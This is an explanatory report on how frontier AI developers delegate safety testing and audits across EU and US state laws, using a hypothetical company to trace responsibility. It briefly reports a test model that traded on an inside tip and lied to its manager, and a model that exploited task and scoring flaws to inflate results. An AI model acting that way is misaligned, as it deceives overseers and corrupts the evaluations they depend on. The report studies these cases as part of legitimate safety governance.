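# Delegated safety verification for frontier AI: relying on affiliates, contractors and outside auditors across jurisdictions

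## What does it mean to delegate safety verification?

Delegated safety verification means having another organisation check an AI company's claims about the safety of its models. That organisation may be a sister company, a hired testing firm, a non-profit research group, an auditor or a government institute. The company relies on the findings when it decides whether to put a model on the market, and often cites them to customers and regulators afterwards.

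Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, and a company that trains them is a frontier developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier while its performance is no more than a year behind the best available, so a model can stop being frontier without changing. Statutes define the category by computing power or revenue, and each sets its own threshold.

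### What safety tests look for

Many tests measure dangerous capabilities. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) groups the gravest risks under weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, and autonomous behaviour by the model. The British government's AI Safety Institute (2024) described automatically putting large sets of questions to a model, bringing in specialists to probe it, and studying how much more a malicious user could do with the model than with a web search. It also described setting tasks for "agents", which are models that plan and use tools over many steps.

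Other tests look for misaligned behaviour, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend or deceives the people it works for. For one demonstration, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, put a language model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio. The model had information that insider trading was illegal. A simulated employee warned that the company might go bankrupt, and a simulated colleague passed on an inside tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and often lied about it when its manager asked. The AI Safety Institute cautioned that a single simulated case does not show how often a model would do this in real use.

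A model's safeguards (its filters, monitors, refusal training and access limits) need their own tests, in which testers try to get past them as an attacker would. The British AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model's safeguards as the other's. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

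Developers usually start by assessing a model's capabilities, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body. If the model crosses a danger threshold, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and asks whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Testing, reviewing and auditing

Safety verification includes both testing a model, which means giving it tasks and recording what it does, and reviewing tests that someone else ran, because either can show whether a claim about the model is true.

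Re-running a developer's test and reviewing its design catch different mistakes. An assessor who re-runs the test can discover errors in how the developer ran it, or find that a small change of wording changes the score. A reviewer who only reads the design will miss those errors but may notice that the test measures the wrong thing. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, a test for bioweapons skill really measures general microbiology, and re-running it would only repeat the wrong measurement. An assessor can also use its own methods instead of the developer's tests, which gives more independent evidence but takes considerable time and requires specialists, who are scarce.

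Sometimes reviewing a developer's tests is the only practical choice. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it retrained a copy to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. Few organisations outside the large laboratories have the equipment to repeat that experiment. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) recounts that OpenAI therefore asked outside assessors to critique its methods and results. The company changed the procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting some recommendations.

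An audit is broader and examines the company itself. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors use confidential information to check a developer's claims and compare its practices with stated standards. The auditors would examine how the developer protects its models from theft, how its staff use models internally and how it makes safety decisions. Even a model that does well on every test can cause harm if someone steals it and removes its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues also define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

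### Four acts inside one word

When a developer says it delegates safety verification, it may mean that someone else runs the test, judges the result, decides whether to release the model, or is accountable for the consequences. The developer can truly delegate only the first two.

A tester has to choose a budget and a "harness", the software that gives a model its tools and memory. The budget is often counted in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a British cyber test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the score was still rising at the highest budget tried.

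Running a safety test and judging its results are separate jobs. METR, a non-profit that estimates how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete, did both for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Its first estimate was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Both estimates used the same test runs, so who judges a result can matter as much as who produces it. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4.

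The decision to release a model stays with the developer. The AI Safety Institute disclaimed responsibility for what developers release after its tests, gave its feedback without any warranty of accuracy, and did not aim to label any system "safe". In later guidance, the AI Security Institute judged the science too young for outside tests to serve as certification. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, a think-tank commentary, notes that the institute has no power to impose decisions on companies, so it could not stop a release. The developer also controls the model, and only the developer can weigh the remaining risk against revenue and competition. It could promise to obey an assessor's verdict, but making that promise and keeping it under pressure would still be the developer's decision.

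### What it means to answer for something

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, regulator or professional body. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Bovens held that accountability requires the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. A developer that publishes a system card, its public report on a model's tests, is being transparent, but it becomes accountable when a particular body can question the card and act on a bad answer. Those two tasks can be split between bodies. In Bovens's example, audit offices expose mismanagement that they cannot punish, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. An assessor of AI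 developers that has no powers can likewise expose problems, provided someone with powers reads its report.

On this definition, when a developer hires a tester, the tester answers to the developer, and the developer still answers to the same courts and regulators as before. Bovens describes the same chain in government, where civil servants answer to a minister, who answers to parliament for their work. The legal counterpart is retained responsibility, the rule that whoever delegates a task still owes the duty the task is meant to fulfill.

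### One claim in five hands

Larkfield Inc., a hypothetical US company, trains a frontier model. Its British subsidiary, Larkfield UK, does research on the model, and its Irish subsidiary, Larkfield Ireland, sells it in the European Union. A contractor that Larkfield does not own runs the cyber tests, and an outside auditor reviews all of this work. All five companies come to rely on a single statement, "this model passed its cyber test".

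The contractor supplied the facts behind the sentence. In March it received a checkpoint, a version of the model saved partway through training, and tested it on fifty hacking tasks with a limit of 10 million tokens each. The model solved nine. Larkfield Inc. had set its danger threshold at fifteen, so it judged the result a pass, put the sentence in its safety report, and trained the model for two more months before release.

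Larkfield UK read the report and turned to other risks. Its researchers had meanwhile built a harness that helps the model stay on task for longer, but nobody asked them whether it would change the score. Larkfield Ireland copied the sentence into the documents it gives to European customers. Its version of the product can browse the web and has different filters, and its staff have never seen the contractor's logs. In the autumn, the auditor confirmed that Larkfield's policy requires a cyber test before release, found a report on file, and recorded that the company had met the requirement.

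Each of the five could defend what it did, but the contractor's finding concerned one checkpoint tested under one budget, and the customers read it as a fact about the product they were buying. The wording never changed, but the conditions behind it were left out. Larkfield's sentence includes none of the conditions that OpenAI recommends test reports state: the system tested, with its tools and safeguards; the budget; the methods for drawing out the model's best performance; and the checks for cheating or deliberate underperformance.

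### The problem of many hands

Suppose a customer now uses the model to break into a hospital's network. The contractor tested what it received, Larkfield Inc. followed its policy, its subsidiaries relied on the parent, and the auditor checked the paperwork. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome, in such different ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible.

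Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, later applied the idea to companies as well as governments. He rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" because everyone could say the same, which would leave nobody responsible. He accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be responsible for a mistake without having foreseen that particular one, as long as mistakes of that kind were likely. If Larkfield Inc.'s engineers knew that testing with a small token budget understates what a model can do, the company could hardly plead that it never thought about the budget.

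Bovens lists four ways a forum can assign responsibility when many people were involved: hold the organisation to account as a single body, hold its head to account for everyone, hold any member to account for the whole, or hold each person to account for his or her own part. Courts and regulators often treat the organisation as one body, which spares them from working out who did what inside it. This works less well for Larkfield, which involves five legal persons, three under common ownership and two outside it. Treating each company as a unit still leaves five that could be to blame.

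Thompson proposes naming the responsible people in advance. Certain individuals would monitor the organisation's structure and change it, or recommend changes, when they see a fault coming. If they neglect that job, everyone knows whom to blame, even when many others contributed to the disaster. He admits the irony that this creates more hands. He also notes that overseers should be independent and well informed, yet the best information comes from years inside an organisation and from friends who work there. He does not claim to have solved this difficulty.

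### Why developers delegate, and what can go wrong

Developers most often delegate safety verification because they lack the expertise to do it themselves. An AI developer may have nobody who can judge whether a model's advice would help in a real virology lab, or whether its hacking skills would work against a defended network. The Frontier Model Forum says developers can get this knowledge from outside specialists instead of keeping a permanent team for every risk. The main danger is that a specialist in the field may not know the model. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber exercises when the harness condensed earlier work and kept the important parts available. A tester who didn't know this would have underestimated the model. Outside testing can also cause harm, and in 2026 OpenAI announced a review of its arrangements with outside testers after incidents in the testers'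 cyber evaluations.

Developers may lack the skill to run tests on classified subjects, as well as the data, which requires a security clearance. A government institute is then the obvious choice to run them, but the developer cannot fully examine its conclusions. The AI Safety Institute kept details of its methods confidential to prevent gaming, and planned to publish only part of its results. CEPA reports that the institute now publishes methods and findings through its open-source platform, Inspect. This helps with ordinary tests but presumably does little for secret ones.

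Developers also delegate because a favourable assessment is more credible when it comes from an outsider. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. The risk is that a developer gains credibility from the assessor's name while still controlling what is reported. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI stated that it has the final say on what goes into its system cards, though it shows assessors any summary of their work before release. OpenAI also reviews and approves what assessors publish from their tests, and offers to pay them. It says that payment never depends on the result and that its review covers confidentiality and factual accuracy, but readers cannot confirm this from a system card.

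The remaining reason to delegate is legal. A statute may require an outside check, and a developer not covered by one may still want evidence of reasonable care in case someone sues. The risk is that the check does only enough to meet the legal need and becomes the "checkbox exercise" that Brundage and colleagues warn against. This risk is current because no standard yet exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves, as Krywko reported in September 2026 in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Larkfield's auditor, who found a report on file and moved on, might have done everything that a loosely worded law required.

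## Who owes the safety duty when someone else does the checking?

In the EU and the three American states with frontier AI laws, the safety duty belongs to the company that develops the model or puts its name on it. All four let that company use outsiders to check safety, but they differ on whether it has to.

| Instrument | Who owes the duty | Must an outsider take part? | Status in October 2026 |
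|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | The provider | No | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | A provider that signs | Yes, to test the model, with two exceptions | Voluntary, published July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | The frontier developer | No, but large developers disclose any outside role | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The frontier developer | No | Takes effect January 2027 |
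| Illinois SB 315 | The frontier developer | Yes, to audit large developers every year | Takes effect January 2027, audits from January 2028 |
| White House Accord | The companies that signed | Yes, as a promise | Voluntary, signed September 2026 |

### The AI Act puts the duty on the provider

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider. Article 3 defines the provider as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark. A company that paid another firm to build its entire model would still be the provider, so hiring a firm only to test the model does not change who owes the duty.

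Article 53 requires the provider to keep technical documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and to give it to the authorities on request. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers that come with the most advanced capabilities. A model is presumed to be in this category if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Its provider must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including attacking it as an adversary would. The provider must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from intruders.

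Article 55 does not require the provider to do this testing with its own staff. Recital 114, in the Act's explanatory preamble, allows for adversarial testing by the provider's own people or by independent outsiders. A provider could comply by outsourcing all its testing or keeping it all in-house, as long as the testing was good enough. Article 55 imposes nothing on Larkfield's contractor, because the contractor neither developed the model nor put its own name on it.

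These articles have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They postpone the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use in hiring, and ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Both sets of rules are separate from the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

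Article 55 describes these duties briefly. To show that it has met them, a provider may rely on a code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

### Outside testers under the Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is relevant only to the small number of providers that Article 55 covers, according to the Commission's website. The independent experts who led the drafting call the Code a voluntary tool in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. A provider can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the drafters warn that following it is not conclusive evidence that the provider has complied.

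A company that signs the Code agrees to assess its model for systemic risks before release. The assessment must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The company must also have qualified independent outsiders test the model "in addition to internal model evaluations". A developer that outsourced all its testing could therefore satisfy Article 55 but, on the natural reading, break its commitment under the Code. The Code does not define "internal", so it is unclear whether testing by a contractor working to the developer's specification would count as internal.

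An independent evaluator may not depend on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates for money, operations or management. It must also reach its conclusions free of the signatory's control, with contracts and conflict-of-interest policies to protect that freedom. Larkfield UK could not qualify, because Larkfield Inc. owns it. The contractor might qualify, because accepting a fee is not obviously the same as depending on it, and the Code sets no share of revenue at which a tester becomes dependent. But it would be hard to call the contractor independent if Larkfield supplied most of its income.

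Evaluators also need expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models and proper information security. They must agree to protect commercial secrets if they need access to them. The signatory must give them adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. It must also supply past test results, computing power and time. The drafters consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

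The tests must draw out as much of the model's ability as a real attacker could, and give the model the tools its users are likely to give it. Larkfield's cyber test would probably fail both requirements, because its token budget was small and the contractor never tested the web-browsing version that Larkfield Ireland sells. If Larkfield had signed the Code, it would be responsible for these failings, because the signatory promises that evaluations will meet the standard. The Code lets a signatory rely on the evaluator's word that it has enough staff, but not on its word that the tests are good enough.

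The developer may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside test without the evaluator's permission. This protects the test, since a developer that kept the questions could train the model on them. But a developer that cannot see the test runs will struggle to tell whether the evaluator made a mistake, and it owes the safety duty either way. A sensible developer would agree on permission with the evaluator before testing starts.

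The Code also commits signatories to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released model versions, and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. Each signatory publishes its criteria for selecting evaluators. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

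### When a developer may skip the outside testers

The Code lets a developer release a model without outside testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model that the developer already knows well. To use this exception, the developer must not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on light-weight benchmarks, leaving aside negligible error and minor gains that do not materially add to the risk. The developer must also have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the new model is materially riskier. The comparison is made separately for each risk, so a model might need outside testing for cyber risk but not for biological risk.

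A reference model must either have gone through the full assessment, with a report submitted to the European AI Office (the Commission body that supervises these models), or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. In both cases, the developer must have detailed knowledge of the model and no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A model from early 2025 can therefore serve as a reference model even if no outsider ever tested it.

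The drafters do not appear to have ruled out a chain of exemptions either. A developer might exempt one model by comparing it with an older one, then use the exempted model as the reference for the next. Each increase in capability could be minor even if the combined increase was not. This probably matters little for new flagship models, which tend to outscore their predecessors and so fail the benchmark condition, but it matters more for the smaller, cheaper versions released between them.

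A developer may also go without outside testing if it searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot appoint one. It has to start the search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If the search fails, the developer must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The drafters had a practical reason to include this exception, because specialists are scarce. But the developer influences whether its own search succeeds. An evaluator that needs confidential information counts as qualified only if it has agreed to protect that information, and good evaluators may refuse if the developer's confidentiality terms are harsh. If the search fails, the developer decides how much extra caution to take because the test is missing.

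A signatory must justify any missing outside evaluation in its Model Report, the safety file it gives the AI Office for each model, so the office can examine the choice to go without one. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the office believes the signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory may send an interim version first and deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. The interim version must describe whether outside evaluators influenced the decision to release, but it need not justify having none, so the office might read that justification only after the public has started using the model.

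### Responsibility inside the company

Signatories must also decide who inside the company is responsible for what. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance among the roles they must assign. A company that follows the Code's model arrangement, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to meet the requirement.

In that arrangement, a board committee oversees how the company manages systemic risk. Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the heads of research or product, are responsible for the risk and manage it. Another executive, perhaps a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their work and cannot also run research or product development. Someone such as the chief audit executive assures the board that the whole system is adequate, with help from internal auditors and, where appropriate,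 outsiders. Smaller companies can use a simpler version.

This resembles Thompson's proposal to name the responsible people in advance. If Larkfield had done this, the head of research could not have blamed the contractor for a test that was too small, because managing the risk was the head of research's job. The chief risk officer would have had to explain why nobody asked Larkfield UK about its new harness.

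The Code lists outside auditors among the "levels" of the organisation to which a signatory can allocate responsibilities. This is the closest the Code comes to placing a safety responsibility on an outsider. The auditor would most naturally take on assurance, which means telling the board whether the company's processes are adequate. Executives would still manage the risk, and the signatory would still owe the duty under Article 55.

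A signatory may release a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, using criteria that it wrote and justified itself. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its assessments, including tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability. It must also explain in the Model Report whether and how the independent evaluators' input affected its decision. It can release the model even if it disagrees with them, but the AI Office will be able to read its reasons.

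### California and New York require disclosure

American state laws use a higher computing threshold than the EU. They define a frontier developer as a company that trains a model, or initiates its training, with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

California's law, SB 53, came first. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building*. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) declares that collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers "taking due care". A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, and a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier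 model. The law firm ZwillGen explains that a large developer's report must summarise its risk assessments and their results and disclose whether third-party evaluators took part. A developer that used no third-party evaluators can meet this disclosure requirement by saying so.

California nearly required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described amendments in 2025 that would have started the audits in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The legislature dropped the audits from the final law.

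Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by an advocacy group, argues that without robust outside verification the state can expect to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The group cites an expert report commissioned by California's governor, which used the tobacco industry to show that companies can distort public understanding even when evidence is available. The criticism is fair but incomplete. A regulator who has only the developer's summary of a test will rarely discover that the test was too easy, but disclosure still helps outsiders check the developer, because a developer that names its evaluators has made a claim they can contradict.

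New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, and the state has since amended it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the amended act as sharing a regulatory template with SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither law requires an audit. The RAISE Act is not yet in force. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the legal site Mondaq, gives its effective date as 1 January 2027, and WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers must register from November.

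### Illinois will require an annual audit

Illinois started from the same template and added a requirement for independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies Illinois as the first state to require such audits of frontier developers. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

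SB 315 takes effect in stages. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency. From 1 January 2028, it must publish and follow a safety framework. It must also retain an auditor every year, starting on that date or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The law sets no date by which the auditor has to finish.

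Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence. They also need experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm that has hired such people before could meet this condition. The developer would then rely on the firm, which would rely on its own contractors. Krywko found that no standard yet exists for a rigorous AI audit, so the reference to accepted standards is optimistic.

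Under SB 315, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, which rules out an auditor that owns shares in the developer. The developer may pay for the audit, but whether and how much it pays cannot depend on the result. SB 315 is less clear about an auditor that earns most of its income from one developer, because it does not define "financial interest". The EU's Code is stricter here and excludes an evaluator that depends financially on the developer.

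The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the law. For security, the developer may restrict note-taking, forbid the auditor to copy or keep material, and require it to read documents on the developer's premises. These rules protect valuable secrets, but they also make it harder for the auditor to defend its conclusions later, because the evidence stays with the developer.

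The auditor must write a report on whether the developer has substantially complied. The report must explain any material deviations and may recommend improvements. It must describe the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. It must also name the people who did the work and be signed by the lead auditor. Finally, it must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including the senior staff responsible for implementation "by the large frontier developer, its employees, and its contractors". SB 315 thus treats a contractor's work as something for the developer to control.

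Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the state's attorney general. It may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removes. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. Officials can request access to the report, but the developer may still make the permitted redactions, so the auditor may see evidence that the officials who enforce the law do not.

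The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the law, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. The deadlines for reporting safety incidents are in Section 15, so an auditor need not check them. The audit has some force because Section 10 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, and the auditor must check whether it did. But the developer writes that framework, so an auditor could confirm that Larkfield applied its chosen danger threshold of fifteen solved hacking tasks without asking whether fifteen was a sensible number.

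The auditor does not have to test a model either. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, contrasts Illinois's independent verification with the EU, California and New York, where developers generally assess and disclose their own risks. That is accurate for the AI Act itself but understates what the Code of Practice requires. A signatory of the Code must normally have outsiders test the model before release, while Illinois will have an outsider examine the company once a year. Larkfield could pass the Illinois audit with a poor cyber test if its framework allowed one. It could also satisfy the Code's outside evaluators and still have careless internal controls. A developer subject to both regimes will therefore need both kinds of outsider.

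### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and that Trump called it "morally binding".

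The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that dismissed its auditor would break a promise to the president without breaking a law. Bovens considers consequences essential to accountability, but here they would be political at most. The accord could still matter because companies that appoint auditors in 2026 or 2027 will have some experience of outside audits before Illinois makes them compulsory.

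### Can the duty pass to the delegate?

None of these laws lets a developer transfer its duty to the organisation that does the checking. Neither Article 55 nor SB 315 contains an express rule about delegation, but the developer keeps the duty because of how each law defines who owes it. The EU provider is whoever develops the model and markets it under its own name, and the American frontier developer is whoever trains the model or initiates its training. Testing or auditing a model meets neither definition. In Illinois, giving an outsider access to a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so the tester does not become part of the supply chain.

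A delegate can acquire duties of its own. SB 315 requires the auditor to follow professional standards and produce a report with the prescribed contents, but this does not reduce the developer's duties. A developer that fails to follow its framework is in breach even if the auditor misses the failure and signs a clean report. The law's compliance section penalizes large frontier developers but sets no penalty for a careless auditor.

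The texts give much less guidance on a developer that honestly relies on a finding that turns out to be wrong. Suppose Larkfield tells the public that its model passed the cyber test, but the contractor's result was badly mistaken. Illinois forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Larkfield could argue that it reasonably trusted a competent contractor, though the argument would be weaker if its own engineers knew that the token budget was too small. Even if the argument succeeded, it would excuse only the false statement, not any failure by Larkfield to follow its own framework.

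The Code gives EU signatories no comparable exception. Instead, its safety margin requires them to expect that some assessments will be wrong and to leave room for the error. A court or regulator might still treat careful reliance on a good evaluator as a reason for leniency, but neither Article 55 nor the Code guarantees this.

Another gap is that neither the Code nor the Illinois law requires a developer to accept the conclusion of an outsider who finds a problem. The Code requires the developer to explain how the evaluators' input affected its decision, and Illinois requires it to publish the auditor's report. If Larkfield's auditor recommended a larger cyber test and Larkfield refused, the refusal alone would not break the Illinois law. The attorney general would have to show that Larkfield had violated the framework it wrote for itself or one of the law's other requirements.

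## Can a developer rely on tests run by its own affiliates?

A test by a sister company can be as good as the developer's own tests, and it usually counts legally as one of them. It is less useful as a second opinion because both companies have the same owner. Before a corporate group can decide how far to rely on such tests, it has to know which of its companies owes the safety duty.

### Laboratories are groups of companies

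Large AI laboratories sell, hire and do research in many countries, and they usually set up a local company in each important one. Under Google's terms of service, users in the European Economic Area contract with Google Ireland Limited. Much of the group's AI research happens at DeepMind, a British company whose published accounts show income from research for other parts of the group. OpenAI's terms for European users also name an Irish company. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has controlled the company that runs OpenAI's business.

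Under the AI Act, the provider is the company that markets the model under its own name. This test is hard to apply when every company in a group trades under the same name, and the name on a customer's contract does not show which of them is the provider.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give several examples, none involving a corporate group. In the one closest to Larkfield, the made-up group, a company develops a model and supplies it to another company in the EU, which builds it into a product. The Commission treats the first company as the provider of the model, while the second may have separate duties for the product. On that reading, Larkfield Inc. is the provider, even though Larkfield Ireland makes the sales.

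If Larkfield Ireland commissioned the model from its parent and sold it under its own name, Larkfield Ireland would be the provider under another of the Commission's examples, even if every engineer worked in America. If Larkfield Inc. instead handed the finished model to its subsidiary outside the EU, Larkfield Inc. would probably still be the provider, because the original developer keeps that role once the product reaches the EU market unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution there. Larkfield Inc. could hardly claim to have done so while its own subsidiary sells the model to Europeans.

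An affiliate that alters the model does not normally become a new provider. Further training by the provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle. A separate company that modifies the model on its own behalf becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the change used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25 operations. Larkfield Ireland used almost no training compute to add its filters and browsing tool, so Larkfield Inc. remains the provider of the model inside the Irish product.

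These guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But the Commission will enforce the Act according to its own reading, so a group that departs from that reading can expect a dispute.

### A subsidiary that has to check its parent

A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before putting a model on the market there. Under Article 54, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative must verify that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and met its duties under Articles 53 and 55. The representative must also keep the documentation available for ten years, and the authorities may contact the representative as well as, or instead of, the provider.

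The representative must be established in the EU, but Article 54 does not require it to be independent. Larkfield Inc. could therefore appoint its subsidiary Larkfield Ireland, a convenient choice because it already deals with European customers. The subsidiary would have to verify its own parent's compliance. If it had reason to think the parent was breaking the Act, it would have to end the appointment and immediately tell the AI Office why.

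Few subsidiaries seem likely to do this. Larkfield Inc. chooses the directors of Larkfield Ireland and can replace them. The duty could still have some effect, because an Irish director who signs off on the parent's compliance has a reason to ask for the contractor's logs. But Article 54 does not specify how deep the verification must go, and a representative might check only that the right documents exist. Customers cannot infer from the appointment that anyone outside the group has examined the model.

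### American laws count the whole group's revenue

The American state laws define affiliates for a different purpose, which is to apply the $500 million revenue limit to the whole group. California's definition, as published by the legal database Counsel Stack, covers any person that directly or indirectly controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controller. The Illinois General Assembly adopted the same wording.

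If Larkfield Inc. earned $300 million from outside customers last year and Larkfield Ireland earned $250 million, their combined $550 million would exceed the threshold. Without this rule, a rich group could avoid the heavier duties by putting its laboratory in a company with little revenue. New York has adopted the same revenue threshold as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *The FRONTIER Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, also counts a developer together with its affiliates, but over the preceding 36 months.

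Counting an affiliate's revenue does not make the affiliate a frontier developer, but a regulator may still need to know who owns the developer. New York will require large developers to file a disclosure statement. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the statement includes ownership information for privately or closely held companies.

California requires a large developer to disclose how far "third-party evaluators" took part in its risk assessments, but the law's definitions do not include "third party", which leaves it unclear whether an affiliate counts. Larkfield UK is a separate legal person from Larkfield Inc., so on a very literal reading it might be a third party. Readers would take the phrase to mean an outsider, however, and a report that used it without mentioning the ownership would mislead them.

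An affiliate is less likely to qualify as an auditor under Illinois law. The law bars an auditor in which the developer has a financial interest, so Larkfield Inc. could not use Larkfield UK, which it owns. Two sister companies under a holding company might argue that neither owns any part of the other, but they would still have to explain how one of them was an "independent third party", as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the auditor.

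### Why an affiliate may be the better tester

None of these rules prevents a developer from using affiliates for its own testing, which can be faster and more secure than using outsiders. An affiliate can often work with the model's weights, training records and unreleased tools without the developer sending them outside the corporate group. The companies may already share secure computers and staff vetting. An outsider would need months to negotiate similar access, and every extra copy of a model increases the risk of theft.

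An affiliate may also know things about the model that no outsider does. Even an honest and independent tester would underestimate the model's hacking skill without Larkfield UK's harness. Larkfield UK's researchers are therefore the obvious people for Larkfield Inc. to ask about the worst its model can do.

The affiliate's researchers also have reasons to want a good result. Larkfield Inc. sets their budget and can close their office, and their shares may gain value when the model is released. Even researchers who ignore these incentives may have learned to test models from the same colleagues as Larkfield's own testers, using the same code. A scoring error in that code would give both companies the same wrong answer.

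An affiliate above the developer in the corporate structure has more power over it than one below. Under the October 2025 reorganisation, OpenAI's safety and security committee belongs to the Foundation and can require a halt to a model's release. Larkfield UK has no such power over its parent. But an affiliate with this authority can still have an interest in the developer's success. After the reorganisation, the Foundation held about a quarter of OpenAI's shares, and most of its directors also sat on the company's board.

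### How much a second check adds

Suppose a model and its safety tests contain 100 faults, and Larkfield Inc. misses 20 of them. A second checker also misses 20% of faults. If the two checkers' errors are independent, the second will miss 20% of the remaining 20, leaving 4. But if the second checker tends to make the same mistakes, it might miss 60% of those 20, leaving 12. These figures and those in the table are hypothetical.

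| Second checker | Share of all faults it misses | Share it misses of the 20 that Larkfield Inc. missed | Faults left out of 100 |
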